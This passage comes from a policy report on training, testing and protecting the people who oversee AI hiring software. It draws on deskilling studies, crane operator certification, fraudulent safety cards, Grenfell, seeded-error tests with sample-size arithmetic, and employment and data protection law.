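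Laboratory experiments are better controlled but mostly cover a single session. In a reading task in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered questions with or without AI, and then all worked alone. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems, against 89% for the others, and skipped more of them. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those who had AI help were worse at debugging and understanding code, especially if they used it passively. Debugging is similar to an overseer's work because both involve finding faults in something that looks finished.

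These experiments show that people learn less, or try less hard, after AI has done the work for them, but not that a recruiter with 15 years' experience will forget how to read an application. A more obvious worry is a new recruiter who has only ever seen applications with the software's ranking attached. The employer may not notice that this recruiter lacks the skill to judge applications alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did better while using AI than they later did alone.

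How people use AI seems to affect how well they work without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to help people decide when to hand work to an AI assistant. Afterwards, participants who had received the feedback did about as well alone as people who had never used the assistant. The retailer's daily check, which the overseer does before seeing the software's ranking, is a simpler safeguard. Other recruiters need similar practice in case the overseer stops the software.

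### A training sequence for one overseer

For the retailer's overseer, an experienced recruiter, the training might run as follows. The two deputies would take it too.

| Step | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Learns what each store job needs and how discrimination arises in hiring, then judges applications without the software and compares reasons with a senior recruiter |
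| Known failures | Studies the provider's list of limitations and the retailer's own record of wrong rejections, with real examples of each |
| Supervised practice | Judges 100 past applications before seeing the software's results, explains each decision to a mentor, and rehearses stopping the software |
| Refreshers | Repeats the second and third steps with output from each new version before it goes live, and at least once a year |

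Domain knowledge has the most evidence behind it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for defects in video games with an AI's help. When the AI described a scene correctly but misjudged whether it contained a defect, testers with detailed knowledge of the task did best, though they were right only 54.6% of the time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no automation bias, and in all four, experts did tasks that suited their work. Experts may simply take such tasks more seriously than paid online volunteers do. But even very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong mammogram ratings.

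*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that West Point cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. However, the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice. West Point also selects its students, so the difference may not come from their training.

The evidence on teaching known failures is mixed. An earlier team taught people the kinds of question on which a language model tended to fail, but their accuracy with the model's help did not improve. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by two measures:

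- coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern;
- error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among cases that fit it.

Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 100 applicants, 40 of whom have foreign job titles, and handles another 60 applicants with foreign job titles correctly. The pattern's coverage is 40% and its error ratio is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. This pattern would be worth teaching because its error ratio exceeds the threshold of 0.5 used by Stringham and colleagues, which means at least one wrong answer in three. The other 60 wrong rejections would still need checking in the ordinary way.

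Useful patterns did exist in the models they examined, but automatic methods found them with uneven success, which may explain the earlier failure. In their own user study, people who had learned the patterns became better at predicting when the model would be wrong. This did not necessarily help them find the right answer, which takes domain knowledge.

The French workshop and the Ontario course, which was more practical than the training it replaced, both support supervised practice, but neither tested AI overseers at work. Which cases trainees practice on probably matters, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The first cases should therefore include some of the software's mistakes. A mentor who asks for reasons would also find the kind of confusion that Bolton missed in Cordova.

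The evidence for refresher training is indirect. Ontario's learners had lost most of their gain in test scores after two years, and a software update can make an overseer's knowledge out of date. On one set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, and it covered 11% of that model's errors. An overseer who kept looking for the old model's mistakes could miss most of the new one's. The retailer needs to know about an update in advance to prepare new training cases, so its contract should require the provider to give notice and let the retailer test the new version first.

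## Checking that the overseer is competent

Bolton Fencing knew its foreman had completed a course but never checked what he understood. A deployer can check an overseer's competence in four ways, but none is both cheap and hard to game.

| Proof | What it shows | What it costs | How people game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The holder attended a course or passed a standard test | A fee and some days of training | Buying the card without the training |
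| Record of experience | The person has done similar work before | A few calls to check references | Claiming false qualifications, or counting years in which nobody checked the work |
| Employer's assessment | Someone who knows the job thinks the person can do it with this equipment | An experienced assessor's time | Passing somebody because the employer needs them at work |
| Observed performance | How many known errors the person catches | Weeks of preparing realistic cases and recording results | Choosing easy cases, warning the person, or flagging everything as wrong |

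### Why crane operators need more than a certificate

In 2010 OSHA decided that construction crane operators would need a certificate or licence. The employer's separate duty to make sure they were competent would have ended when that requirement took effect. Many people in the industry called ending the duty a step backwards for safety. OSHA twice postponed the deadline, and its final rule, *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), made the employer's duty permanent. Under 29 CFR 1926.1427, an employer must train operators, ensure that they are certified or licensed, and evaluate them on the equipment they will use before they work without continuous supervision.

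OSHA's main reason for not relying on certificates alone was that they cover too little. According to the operating engineers' union, the practical exam tests only basic operation, such as lifting a load, guiding it through a course and lowering it. It leaves out lifting a load the operator cannot see, working near power lines and judging the wind. Every employer OSHA consulted said it would not let someone run its cranes based on a certificate alone, and some compared the certificate to a learner's permit. Two of the people OSHA consulted feared that relying on certificates would make contractors less careful about checking operators themselves.

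An operator can be certified for a type of crane and still not be qualified to use a particular crane of that type. A crane belonging to Deep South Crane & Rigging collapsed and killed four people. The operator had a certificate for that type of crane, but this crane's controls differed significantly from the ones the operator knew. OSHRC found that the operator was not qualified to use it, and a federal appeals court agreed.

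More detailed certificates would not have solved the problem. The 2010 rule required certificates to specify a crane's lifting capacity as well as its type. One company complained that its operator, certified up to 21 tons, had to take a different exam to use a 23-ton crane. OSHA found no safety benefit in this requirement and dropped it, for an estimated one-time saving of $25.7 million. HAAG Engineering, which investigates crane accidents, thought certifying operators for every existing model would take decades, and new models would keep arriving. AI products change much faster than cranes, so a certificate in AI oversight could cover general matters such as automation bias but could hardly cover the current version of one retailer's hiring software.

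OSHA expected the evaluations to cost employers $1.48 million a year, or about $13 for each of some 117,000 operators. This average is lower than the price of an evaluation because most employers already evaluated their operators. OSHA based its case on individual accidents and the opinions of people in the industry, rather than on a comparison of accident rates with and without evaluation. But nobody who commented on the proposal opposed the employer's duty to evaluate, and its supporters included an organisation that issues the certificates.

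The quality of an employer's assessment depends on who carries it out. CICB, a crane training company, describes a small 2019 survey of 89 employers by the NCCCO Foundation. Three-quarters believed that a certificate qualified an operator to evaluate others, and only 20% were re-evaluating operators correctly. An employer with an idle crane also has a reason to pass whoever is available. OSHA asked whether independent assessors should evaluate operators instead, but the one reply it describes said they might be hard to find and would do no better. The retailer from the earlier sections could reduce this conflict of interest by having a senior recruiter from another part of the company assess its overseer, since that person has no vacancies to fill.

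### New York's false training cards

New York City requires most construction workers to have 40 hours of safety training, which they prove with a card. Between December 2019 and April 2023, Valor Security & Investigations issued cards and certificates to about 20,000 people without training them, according to *D.A. Bragg Announces Guilty Plea of Valor Security* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office). One of them, Ivan Frias, died in 2022 after falling from the 15th floor of a building site.

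The cards cost $300 to $600 each. Safety+Health's *Guilty pleas for NYC company accused of issuing fraudulent OSHA training cards* reports that Valor also supplied supervisor cards and that many of the documents were backdated. Our Town Downtown's *Valor Security Indicted for Fraudulent Safety Training of Over 20,000 Students* quotes the reply "tomorrow after 5pm" to a message asking how fast someone could get a 40-hour certificate.

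Valor and its president, Alexander Shaporov, pleaded guilty in June 2025 to attempted enterprise corruption, reckless endangerment and filing false documents. In October 2025 Shaporov was sentenced to a year in jail and 100 hours of community service and forfeited $100,000, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Statements From Manhattan District Attorney Bragg and DOI Commissioner Strauber* (2025). The forfeiture comes to about $5 per student. Valor lost its security licence. A court had already convicted one of the brokers who sold the cards (Khafagy, *Fake Safety Card Broker Convicted By Manhattan DA*, 2024).

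The prosecution did not end the problem. In September 2026 Brooklyn prosecutors charged another company, Redcode, and two men. BKReader's *Brooklyn Company Accused of Selling Fake Construction Safety Cards* reports that city investigators posed as construction workers in 2025 and that the men allegedly agreed to provide cards for $500 each without the full training. The defendants are presumed innocent and were next due in court on 4 November. Martínez (2026), in *NYC refuerza la seguridad en obras de construcción tras muertes*, later reported that workers affected by an alleged fraud involving some 2,000 cards needed valid replacements.

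Redcode allegedly sent false attendance records to the city's buildings department and a training intermediary, which led to cards being issued. If so, a site manager who checked one of these cards would have found it authentic. Asking the worker to put on a harness and attach it correctly would have been a better check. The investigators tested the school in a similar way, by posing as customers and watching what it did.

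### Why Britain dropped its explicit competence rule

Even honest certification can become a paper exercise. Britain's 2007 construction regulations required anyone appointing a contractor or designer to check their competence, and an appendix to the official code of practice gave detailed criteria. HSE called the industry's response "heavy-handed and in many cases burdensome", particularly for smaller firms, in the 2014 consultation that also proposed abolishing the CDM co-ordinator.

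Commercial assessment schemes had multiplied, each with its own requirements and reassessment dates. HSE wanted clients to stop making contractors repeat paperwork they had already done for someone else. It also wanted principal contractors to stop demanding competence cards from occasional visitors. Applying the word "competence" to whole companies had also caused confusion, because it was hard to tell whether a company had met the requirement. HSE concluded that firms were focusing on the process of proving competence instead of the result, and that leadership and professional bodies would do more good than an explicit rule.

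HSE proposed to require only suitable information, instruction, training and supervision. The regulations that took effect in 2015 kept other requirements too, including a duty to check an appointee's skills, knowledge and experience, so the change mainly removed the detailed criteria. HSE had good evidence that the old system wasted money, but much less evidence that employers would check competence better without it. The later complaints about underqualified principal designers suggest that some clients hardly checked at all.

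### The fire risk assessor at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. The organisation that managed the tower for the local council had relied on one consultant, Carl Stokes, to assess the fire risk in its buildings. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), Stokes first worked under contracts for medium- and low-risk buildings. When that work ended in 2012, the organisation kept him on without a new contract or selection process, and he became responsible for all 650 of its properties. The chief executive assumed there had been a formal selection process.

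Inside Housing reported from the hearings that Stokes had submitted a sample assessment in 2010, before he was hired, with letters after his name for qualifications he did not have. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that he had misrepresented his qualifications and experience. Asking the bodies that award those qualifications would have been an easy way to check.

Checking Stokes's work would have been easy too. He copied passages from one assessment to the next, and sometimes from one building to another. His 2014 assessment and both of his 2016 assessments of Grenfell Tower described the condition of pigeon netting on the balconies, but the tower had no balconies. The Inquiry called this "simply lazy and careless". Anyone who had seen the tower could have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about fire. But the staff who reviewed his assessments were there to check whether colleagues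 had completed the recommended repairs and whether the building had obviously changed, not to judge the quality of the assessments.

Another assessor, Leon Taylor, gave a second opinion in June 2014, when he inspected some of the flats' front doors for the organisation's repairs company. He found that some of the automatic door closers were disconnected, and recommended working ones for every flat. The Inquiry saw no evidence that anybody acted on this. Stokes had reported loose closers in 2011, but he assumed that the manufacturer had fixed them and did not check at his next assessment. On the night of the fire, many of the closers were missing or did not work, so doors stayed open and smoke filled the lobbies.

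Better checks on Stokes might have led to working doors. They would not have removed the combustible cladding through which the fire spread, and nobody had expressly instructed him to consider the outside walls. His seven years with the organisation were little proof of competence because nobody had measured the quality of his work.

#### The rules after the fire

A government-commissioned review by the engineer Judith Hackitt concluded in 2018 that the people who design, build and manage high-rise blocks had no consistent way of showing their competence. Since October 2023, England's building regulations have required anyone who designs or carries out building work to have the necessary skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours, and companies to have the necessary organisational capability. These duties add to the 2015 rules and do not reverse them, because they concern whether the building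 itself meets the regulations, while the 2015 rules concern people's safety during construction. "Behaviours" is a useful addition, because someone like Stark's foreman in Peoria can know a rule and still ignore it.

The 2023 duties do not cover someone who assesses fire risk in a finished building. Concern about these assessors goes back at least to a fatal fire in 2009 at Lakanal House, another London block, after which the government preferred to let the industry regulate itself, according to slides by the law firm DWF. The Inquiry recommended mandatory accreditation, which the government has accepted, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026), published in February. A British standard on assessors' competence, BS 8674, appeared in August 2025. The ministry expected to open a consultation by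 the end of May 2026 and then introduce legislation "when parliamentary time allows".

Accreditation should catch an assessor who lists false credentials after their name, but it will catch one who describes balconies that the building doesn't have only if the certification body also reads some of the assessor's reports.

### Testing with known errors

The most direct way for an employer to find out whether an overseer catches errors is to place cases with known errors among the real ones, without telling the overseer which they are. These are called seeded test cases.

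Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners by using software to insert a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener notices the threat and presses a button, a message explains that it was a test. The software records every hit and miss, so an airport can measure performance during ordinary work.

A picture on a screen tests only the person watching the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. One investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. An employer that wants to know whether its overseer can stop the software, and not only spot an error, needs a drill in which the overseer actually stops it.

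Seeding errors into ordinary work matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this in 2013 with breast scans at an urban hospital. They added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. An overseer who does well in training where errors are common may therefore do much worse in ordinary work, where they are rare.

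#### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an employer wants 95% confidence that an overseer catches at least 90% of errors. The test must be long enough that someone who catches only 90% would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

If the employer allows no misses, the chance that this person catches all *n* errors is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

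The employer therefore needs 29 cases. If it allows one miss, it must add the chance of missing exactly one of the *n* cases:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number of cases that works is 46, which gives a total of 4.8%. With 45, the total is 5.2%, which is just too high. The same method gives 61 cases for two misses.

A strict test also fails many good overseers. Someone who catches 95% of errors comfortably meets the standard but will usually miss at least one case in 29:

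| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the overseer catches 90% | If 95% | If 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

A longer test is less likely to fail a good overseer, so an employer that can run 61 cases should do so. It should also choose the length before it starts. If it begins with 29 cases, sees one miss and then adds 17 more to reach 46, a person who catches only 90% has about a 7% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Unlimited retakes are worse, because over ten attempts at the 29-case test, that person would have a 38% chance of passing at least once.

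The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment, who caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors, would almost never pass any of these tests. A failed test is still useful. If an overseer catches 20 of 29 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 49% and 85%, so the retailer knows that many wrong rejections are getting through. It can then lower the number that triggers a stop, add a second reader or narrow what the software decides.

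The AI Act sets no figure, so the 90% standard is a choice. To show a catch rate of 99%, an employer would need 299 cases without a miss, which is more than most could prepare. Where a missed error could kill someone, the employer should therefore not depend on an overseer's vigilance alone.

#### Running the test at the retailer

The retailer's overseer reads 20 rejections a day. If the compliance team adds one seeded error a day, a 29-case test takes about six weeks. At two a week, it takes about 15 weeks but keeps the error rate closer to normal. The overseer should know that the retailer runs such tests, but not when the cases will come. The compliance team should choose the cases without showing them to the recruitment department, which might want the overseer to pass.

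Compliance should test the overseer with invented applicants or old applications with the names changed, and remove these cases before any messages go out. It also has to tell the overseer straight after each decision that the case was a test. Otherwise the seeded errors would count towards the limit of three wrong rejections a week, and the tests would keep stopping the software.

An overseer who marked every rejection as wrong would catch all 29 errors without being able to tell a wrong rejection from a correct one. A second recruiter should therefore reread a sample of the real rejections that the overseer marked as wrong, to see how many were correct. The result should be reported with the catch rate.

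### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

The calculation holds only if the seeded cases are a fair sample of the errors the overseer will meet. If all 29 involve foreign job titles, a perfect score is little evidence that the overseer will catch errors about applicants with gaps in their employment. An employer that wants the same confidence about each of four kinds of error needs 29 cases of each, or 116 altogether.

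Test errors taken from the retailer's record of past mistakes are probably easier to spot than average, because somebody already noticed them. Invented errors can be easier still, because a person making up a wrong rejection will tend to choose an obviously excellent applicant. An overseer may also come to recognise the style of invented cases, as a screener may recognise a familiar picture of a gun.

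A better method is to look for errors that nobody has caught. Two senior recruiters could separately read a random sample of rejected applications in full, without seeing the software's reasons, and then compare their conclusions. If 5% of rejections are wrong, they would have to read about 580 to find 29 errors. At six minutes each, that is 58 hours for each recruiter. This is a lot of work for one test, but the retailer can reuse the cases to test its deputies, and it also gets an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. The test will still leave out errors that both recruiters miss, so it will probably overstate the overseer's competence a little.

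To test whether anyone would notice the software rejecting a whole group, which single applications cannot test, the retailer could give its compliance analysts a set of past results with an artificial gap between two groups and see whether they report the gap.

### When an update calls for a retest

The crane rule's approach to new equipment would also be sensible for software updates. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, explains that an employer may let an operator use different equipment without another evaluation if the employer can demonstrate that it doesn't require substantially different skills, knowledge or ability to recognise risk. For example, someone who has shown they can operate a large crane in a complicated set-up may not need another evaluation for a smaller crane of the same type with the same operating system, if the tasks are similar.

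The retailer could apply this by running the old and new versions of its software on the same past applications before an update goes live. If both make the same kinds of mistake at similar rates, the overseer's earlier test result is still some evidence of competence. The overseer needs a full retest if the new version makes unfamiliar mistakes or gives more convincing reasons for wrong decisions. They also need one if the provider redesigns the screen so that it shows different information, much as a new crane may have its controls in a different place.

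The overseer should be retested even if the new version is more accurate. Its remaining errors will be rarer and may be subtler, and rarity made the radiologists miss more cancers.

If the provider updates its software every month, a six-week test will never finish before the next version arrives. In that case, the retailer could give the overseer a short test on the new version's mistakes before that version goes live, and continue seeding errors into the daily work afterwards. Until there are enough results, a second recruiter should read the same daily sample. If the retailer cannot spare a second recruiter, it should ask the provider to let it keep the old version longer.

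## Protecting the overseer from retaliation and from blame

An overseer who passes every test may still hesitate to stop the software. If the retailer's overseer switches it off in December, the head of recruitment may penalise them at the next pay review. If the overseer leaves it running and it rejects hundreds of good applicants, the retailer may blame the overseer by saying that a competent person was in charge.

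European law has long protected workplace safety staff from retaliation, and it protects data protection officers too. The AI Act has no equivalent protection for overseers. American safety law reduces the risk of blame by holding the employer responsible for what its supervisors knew.

### Protection for safety workers

Article 7 of the Framework Directive (Council of the European Communities, *Council Directive 89/391/EEC*, 1989) requires employers to designate one or more workers to deal with occupational risks. Under Article 7(2), employers may not put these workers at "any disadvantage" because of that work, and must give them enough time to do it. On a plain reading, "disadvantage" includes a lost promotion or worse shifts as well as dismissal.

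A directive takes effect mainly through national law. In Britain, section 100(1)(a) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for carrying out, or proposing to carry out, health and safety activities for which the employer had designated them. The employee does not need two years' service to bring such a claim, which mattered to Carl Sinclair because he had worked for his employer for less than 11 weeks.

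#### Sinclair v Trackwork

Trackwork, a railway engineering company with 455 employees, hired Sinclair as a track maintenance supervisor in October 2018. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr C Sinclair v Trackwork Ltd*, he was to introduce a safety procedure based on the standard for Britain's main railway lines. The crews were used to looser local arrangements, and there was no evidence that anyone had told them about his task.

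Within three weeks, Sinclair found a two-man crew working without the safety briefing he expected. One of them told him crews of two did not do briefings. Sinclair reported this to his manager, Jonathan Airey, who told him to make sure they always followed a safe system. But 12 of the 14 people who reported to Airey later complained about Sinclair. They called him aggressive and a know-it-all, objected to his personal stories, and said he worried too much about safe systems of work. The tribunal found that they had exaggerated some of this. Trackwork dismissed him in December.

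Employment Judge Brain accepted that Sinclair had only done what Trackwork asked, but ruled against him "with a heavy heart". Brain thought a company with such a good safety record was unlikely to dismiss someone for doing safety work. Brain thought Trackwork had dismissed Sinclair because a loyal workforce was upset, even though the company's poor management had caused the upset.

Mr Justice Choudhury, sitting in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, overturned this decision in *Mr C Sinclair v Trackwork Ltd* (2021). A tribunal must first ask whether the employer designated the person for safety work and whether the person did that work. Nobody disputed either point in this case. The tribunal must then ask whether the safety work was the main reason for the dismissal. An employer may rely on a different reason, such as the employee's behaviour, only if that reason is genuinely separable from the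 safety work.

Choudhury held that the friction could not be separated from Sinclair's doing his job, because it came directly from it. Colleagues often resist a new safety system, and the law is meant partly to protect people from that resistance. If an employer could cite colleagues' annoyance as an independent reason, the law would provide very little protection.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that an employee could lose protection by acting in a way that was wholly unreasonable, malicious or irrelevant to the task. Trackwork argued on appeal that Sinclair's personal behaviour was the real reason for the dismissal. But the first tribunal had not found this, and the dismissal letter had expressly ruled out the most serious incident, a physical confrontation on site, as a reason.

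The law firm DAC Beachcroft concluded that employers should be very cautious about penalising even a heavy-handed or abrasive safety worker, because section 44 of the same Act covers detriments short of dismissal. Still, the appeal hearing came almost two years after Sinclair lost his job, and the case then went back to the first tribunal for a decision on the remedy. Trackwork could probably have avoided much of the dispute by explaining Sinclair's role to the crews on his first day. A deployer should likewise explain its overseer's powers to everyone before the overseer first uses them.

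These rules concern health and safety at work, so few AI overseers could rely on them. If a building firm designates someone to oversee an AI-controlled excavator, the rules would probably protect that person. The retailer's overseer protects job applicants from unfair rejection, which is not a health and safety matter.

### The data protection officer

The data protection officer is a closer model for an AI overseer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, public bodies must appoint one, and so must organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation and monitors whether it complies with the law.

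Article 38(3) of the GDPR gives the data protection officer three safeguards. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer must also report directly to the highest level of management. However, the GDPR does not give the officer power to stop the organisation's use of data. The AI Act, by contrast, requires an overseer to have authority but does not protect them when they use it.

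#### What counts as dismissal, and what counts as a conflict

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these safeguards in *Leistritz* (2022) and *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). The safeguards cover any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, if the reason is how the officer performed the role. An outside consultant has the same protection as an employee.

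National law can go further. German law requires just cause to remove a data protection officer, even when the reason is unrelated to data protection. It also protects the officer's employment for a year after the role ends, which makes it harder to remove an officer from the post and dismiss them a month later. These rules apply to private companies only if the law requires them to have an officer.

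In the X-FAB case, the company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees. X-FAB removed him as officer in 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and later argued that the two roles conflicted. The CJEU accepted that Germany could require just cause for dismissing an officer, unless this forced a company to keep one who was no longer qualified, failed to do the job properly or had a conflict of interest. An officer has a conflict if another role leads them to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, since they would then review their own decisions. National courts must decide case by case whether a conflict exists. Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled in X-FAB's favour.

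This test would suit the retailer's compliance team, which reviews the software's overall results and should not choose how recruitment uses it. It would suit the daily overseer less well, because correcting a wrong rejection means taking part in the decision. A ban on retaliation would suit both the compliance team and the daily overseer.

#### Fines for conflicted officers

Regulators have fined organisations for appointing data protection officers who had to check their own work. The Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022) announced a €525,000 fine, not yet final at the time, against a subsidiary of an online retail group. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for the subsidiary.

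Other fines have varied widely. Enforcement Tracker's *Polish Postal Service* records that Poland's regulator fined the postal service €232,379 in January 2026 for appointing a data protection officer who also had managerial authority over security, without analysing whether that person could be independent. Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all* describes a case, published in March 2025, in which Norway's regulator imposed a fine of about €333,000. An Austrian COVID-19 testing laboratory paid €5,000 for appointing its managing director as data protection officer, according to Mondaq's *Conflict of interest and the data protection officer under the GDPR*.

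Some organisations do analyse conflicts of interest, but badly. The Polish regulator, UODO, criticised one organisation because the person with the possible conflict had approved the analysis of it. Rules against conflicts are relatively easy to enforce, since a regulator can often identify conflicts from job titles and company records. Proving retaliation, as Sinclair did, requires showing why the employer acted.

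#### The 2023 survey

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how the role of data protection officer was working. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, reported the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The report drew on 17,490 completed questionnaires, of which organisations filled in 15,108 and officers themselves only 2,382.

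Few respondents reported open retaliation. Depending on the country, between 0% and 4.35% said that an officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. Breaches of the ban on instructions were more common. In the median country, 13.8% of respondents said that their officer received instructions on how to carry out the role, and in eight countries the figure exceeded 20%. In four countries, at least 30% said that the officer was not expected to report to top management.

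An employer can also weaken an officer by controlling their budget or limiting their time. In the median country, about 47% of officers with a budget controlled it themselves. One authority warned that an officer without this control might avoid criticising the organisation for fear of budget cuts. CEDPO's *DPO Survey 2024 Results Report* found that a third of internal officers spent less than half their working time on the role.

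Officers gave less favourable answers than organisations did:

| Average share of respondents saying that | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| the officer's tasks are clearly defined in writing | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| the officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| the organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Part of this gap may reflect national differences, because most authorities questioned either organisations or officers, but not both. Employers also have little reason to admit to a regulator that they punished an officer, so the figures on retaliation are probably too low. The survey does not compare these officers with officers who lack legal protection, so it cannot show how much the safeguards help. It does suggest that an employer who is banned from dismissing an overseer still has many other ways to make the overseer ineffective.

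The EDPB recommended setting out a data protection officer's duties and working conditions in a letter of engagement, and letting officers collect evidence of interference. One authority had found that organisations reporting no retaliation had also done nothing to prevent it. An AI overseer needs such a letter more than a data protection officer does, because only the officer can also rely on Article 38 of the GDPR.

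### What protects an AI overseer

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act forbids a deployer from dismissing, demoting or instructing its overseer. Article 26 requires "support", but the Act does not give the overseer a claim if management withholds it.

Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation, and if a whistleblower suffers harm after a report, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. This protection is valuable, but it covers reporting a breach, and an overseer's main task is to stop the system. The retailer's overseer has to stop the software after three wrong rejections in a week, even if no one has broken the law. And until December 2027, a retailer that ignores its overseer does not breach Article 26.

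California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to protecting a designated role. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. But the rules apply only to companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and only to reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the Act, so they do not protect a recruiter who stops a retailer's hiring software.

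Lawmakers could supply the missing protection against retaliation with a short rule extending the wording of Article 7(2) of the Framework Directive to anyone assigned under Article 26 of the AI Act. Until they do, an overseer should write down the reasons for each stop and any suspected breach of the law, so that the note might also qualify as a protected report. Without that protection, the overseer depends on ordinary employment law and whatever the deployer promises.

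### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar term, "liability sink".

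They show how this could happen with a medical tool they are developing that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a complication within six months. The clinician can disregard the prediction. But staff at many clinics entered the training data over several years, and the data may include too few patients from some groups. A clinician who sees "low risk" on the screen cannot see this weakness, but is the person the patient will meet if the prediction is wrong.

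#### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the driver's inattention was only part of the explanation. Ryan and colleagues recount that the software kept reclassifying the woman and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path or warn the driver in time. Uber had also switched off an automatic braking system.

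The investigators criticized how Uber supervised its drivers. Uber had underestimated automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. It rarely checked its recordings of drivers at work, and some months before the crash it had removed the second employee from each car. A later analysis described pressure to deliver a working car and staff who felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.

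| Contributing factor | Responsible | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Did not watch the road | Safety driver | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Did little to check that drivers were watching | Uber | No court ruling |
| Analysed the risks of the test car poorly | Uber | No court ruling |
| Switched off automatic braking | Uber | No court ruling |
| Had a weak safety culture | Uber | No court ruling |
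| Regulated test cars too loosely | State and federal regulators | None |

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court without admitting liability. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years' probation. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable when such a system causes harm.

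The case fits Elish's idea only partly. The driver could have put the phone away and might have prevented the death if she had been watching, so she was not simply taking the blame for a machine beyond her control. But the company gave one person a monotonous job that it should have expected people to do badly, and it rarely checked how they did it. The driver and the company both contributed to the death, but only the driver was convicted.

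Dividing blame more fairly would require working out beforehand who can prevent what. Ryan and colleagues propose drawing a diagram of every person and organisation whose work affects safety, then asking whether each task could be left out, done late, done badly, given to the wrong person or given to someone with too much else to do. At Uber, this might have led someone to ask who was checking on the drivers. The method draws on established safety analysis, but neither of their examples proves that it would prevent an accident. They demonstrated it on the Tempe crash after the investigators had published their findings, and on a medical tool still in development.

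### Sending the failure back to the employer

US workplace safety law largely avoids putting the blame on the overseer, because OSHA fines employers, not their employees. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, a company usually cannot claim it didn't know what its supervisor knew. Bolton Fencing, not its foreman, received the $5,000 penalty.

An employer can escape liability by proving that it could not have prevented an employee's misconduct. It must show that it had a suitable rule, taught it to staff, checked whether they followed it and acted when they did not. This defense gives employers a reason to do the work that Uber neglected.

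Imputed knowledge has two weaknesses. When a supervisor breaks the rule, some federal appeals courts treat the company as knowing about the violation only if there is evidence that it could have foreseen it. The misconduct defence is also easier to establish for an employer with a record of discipline, so a company may have a legal reason to blame its overseer even though the overseer cannot be fined.

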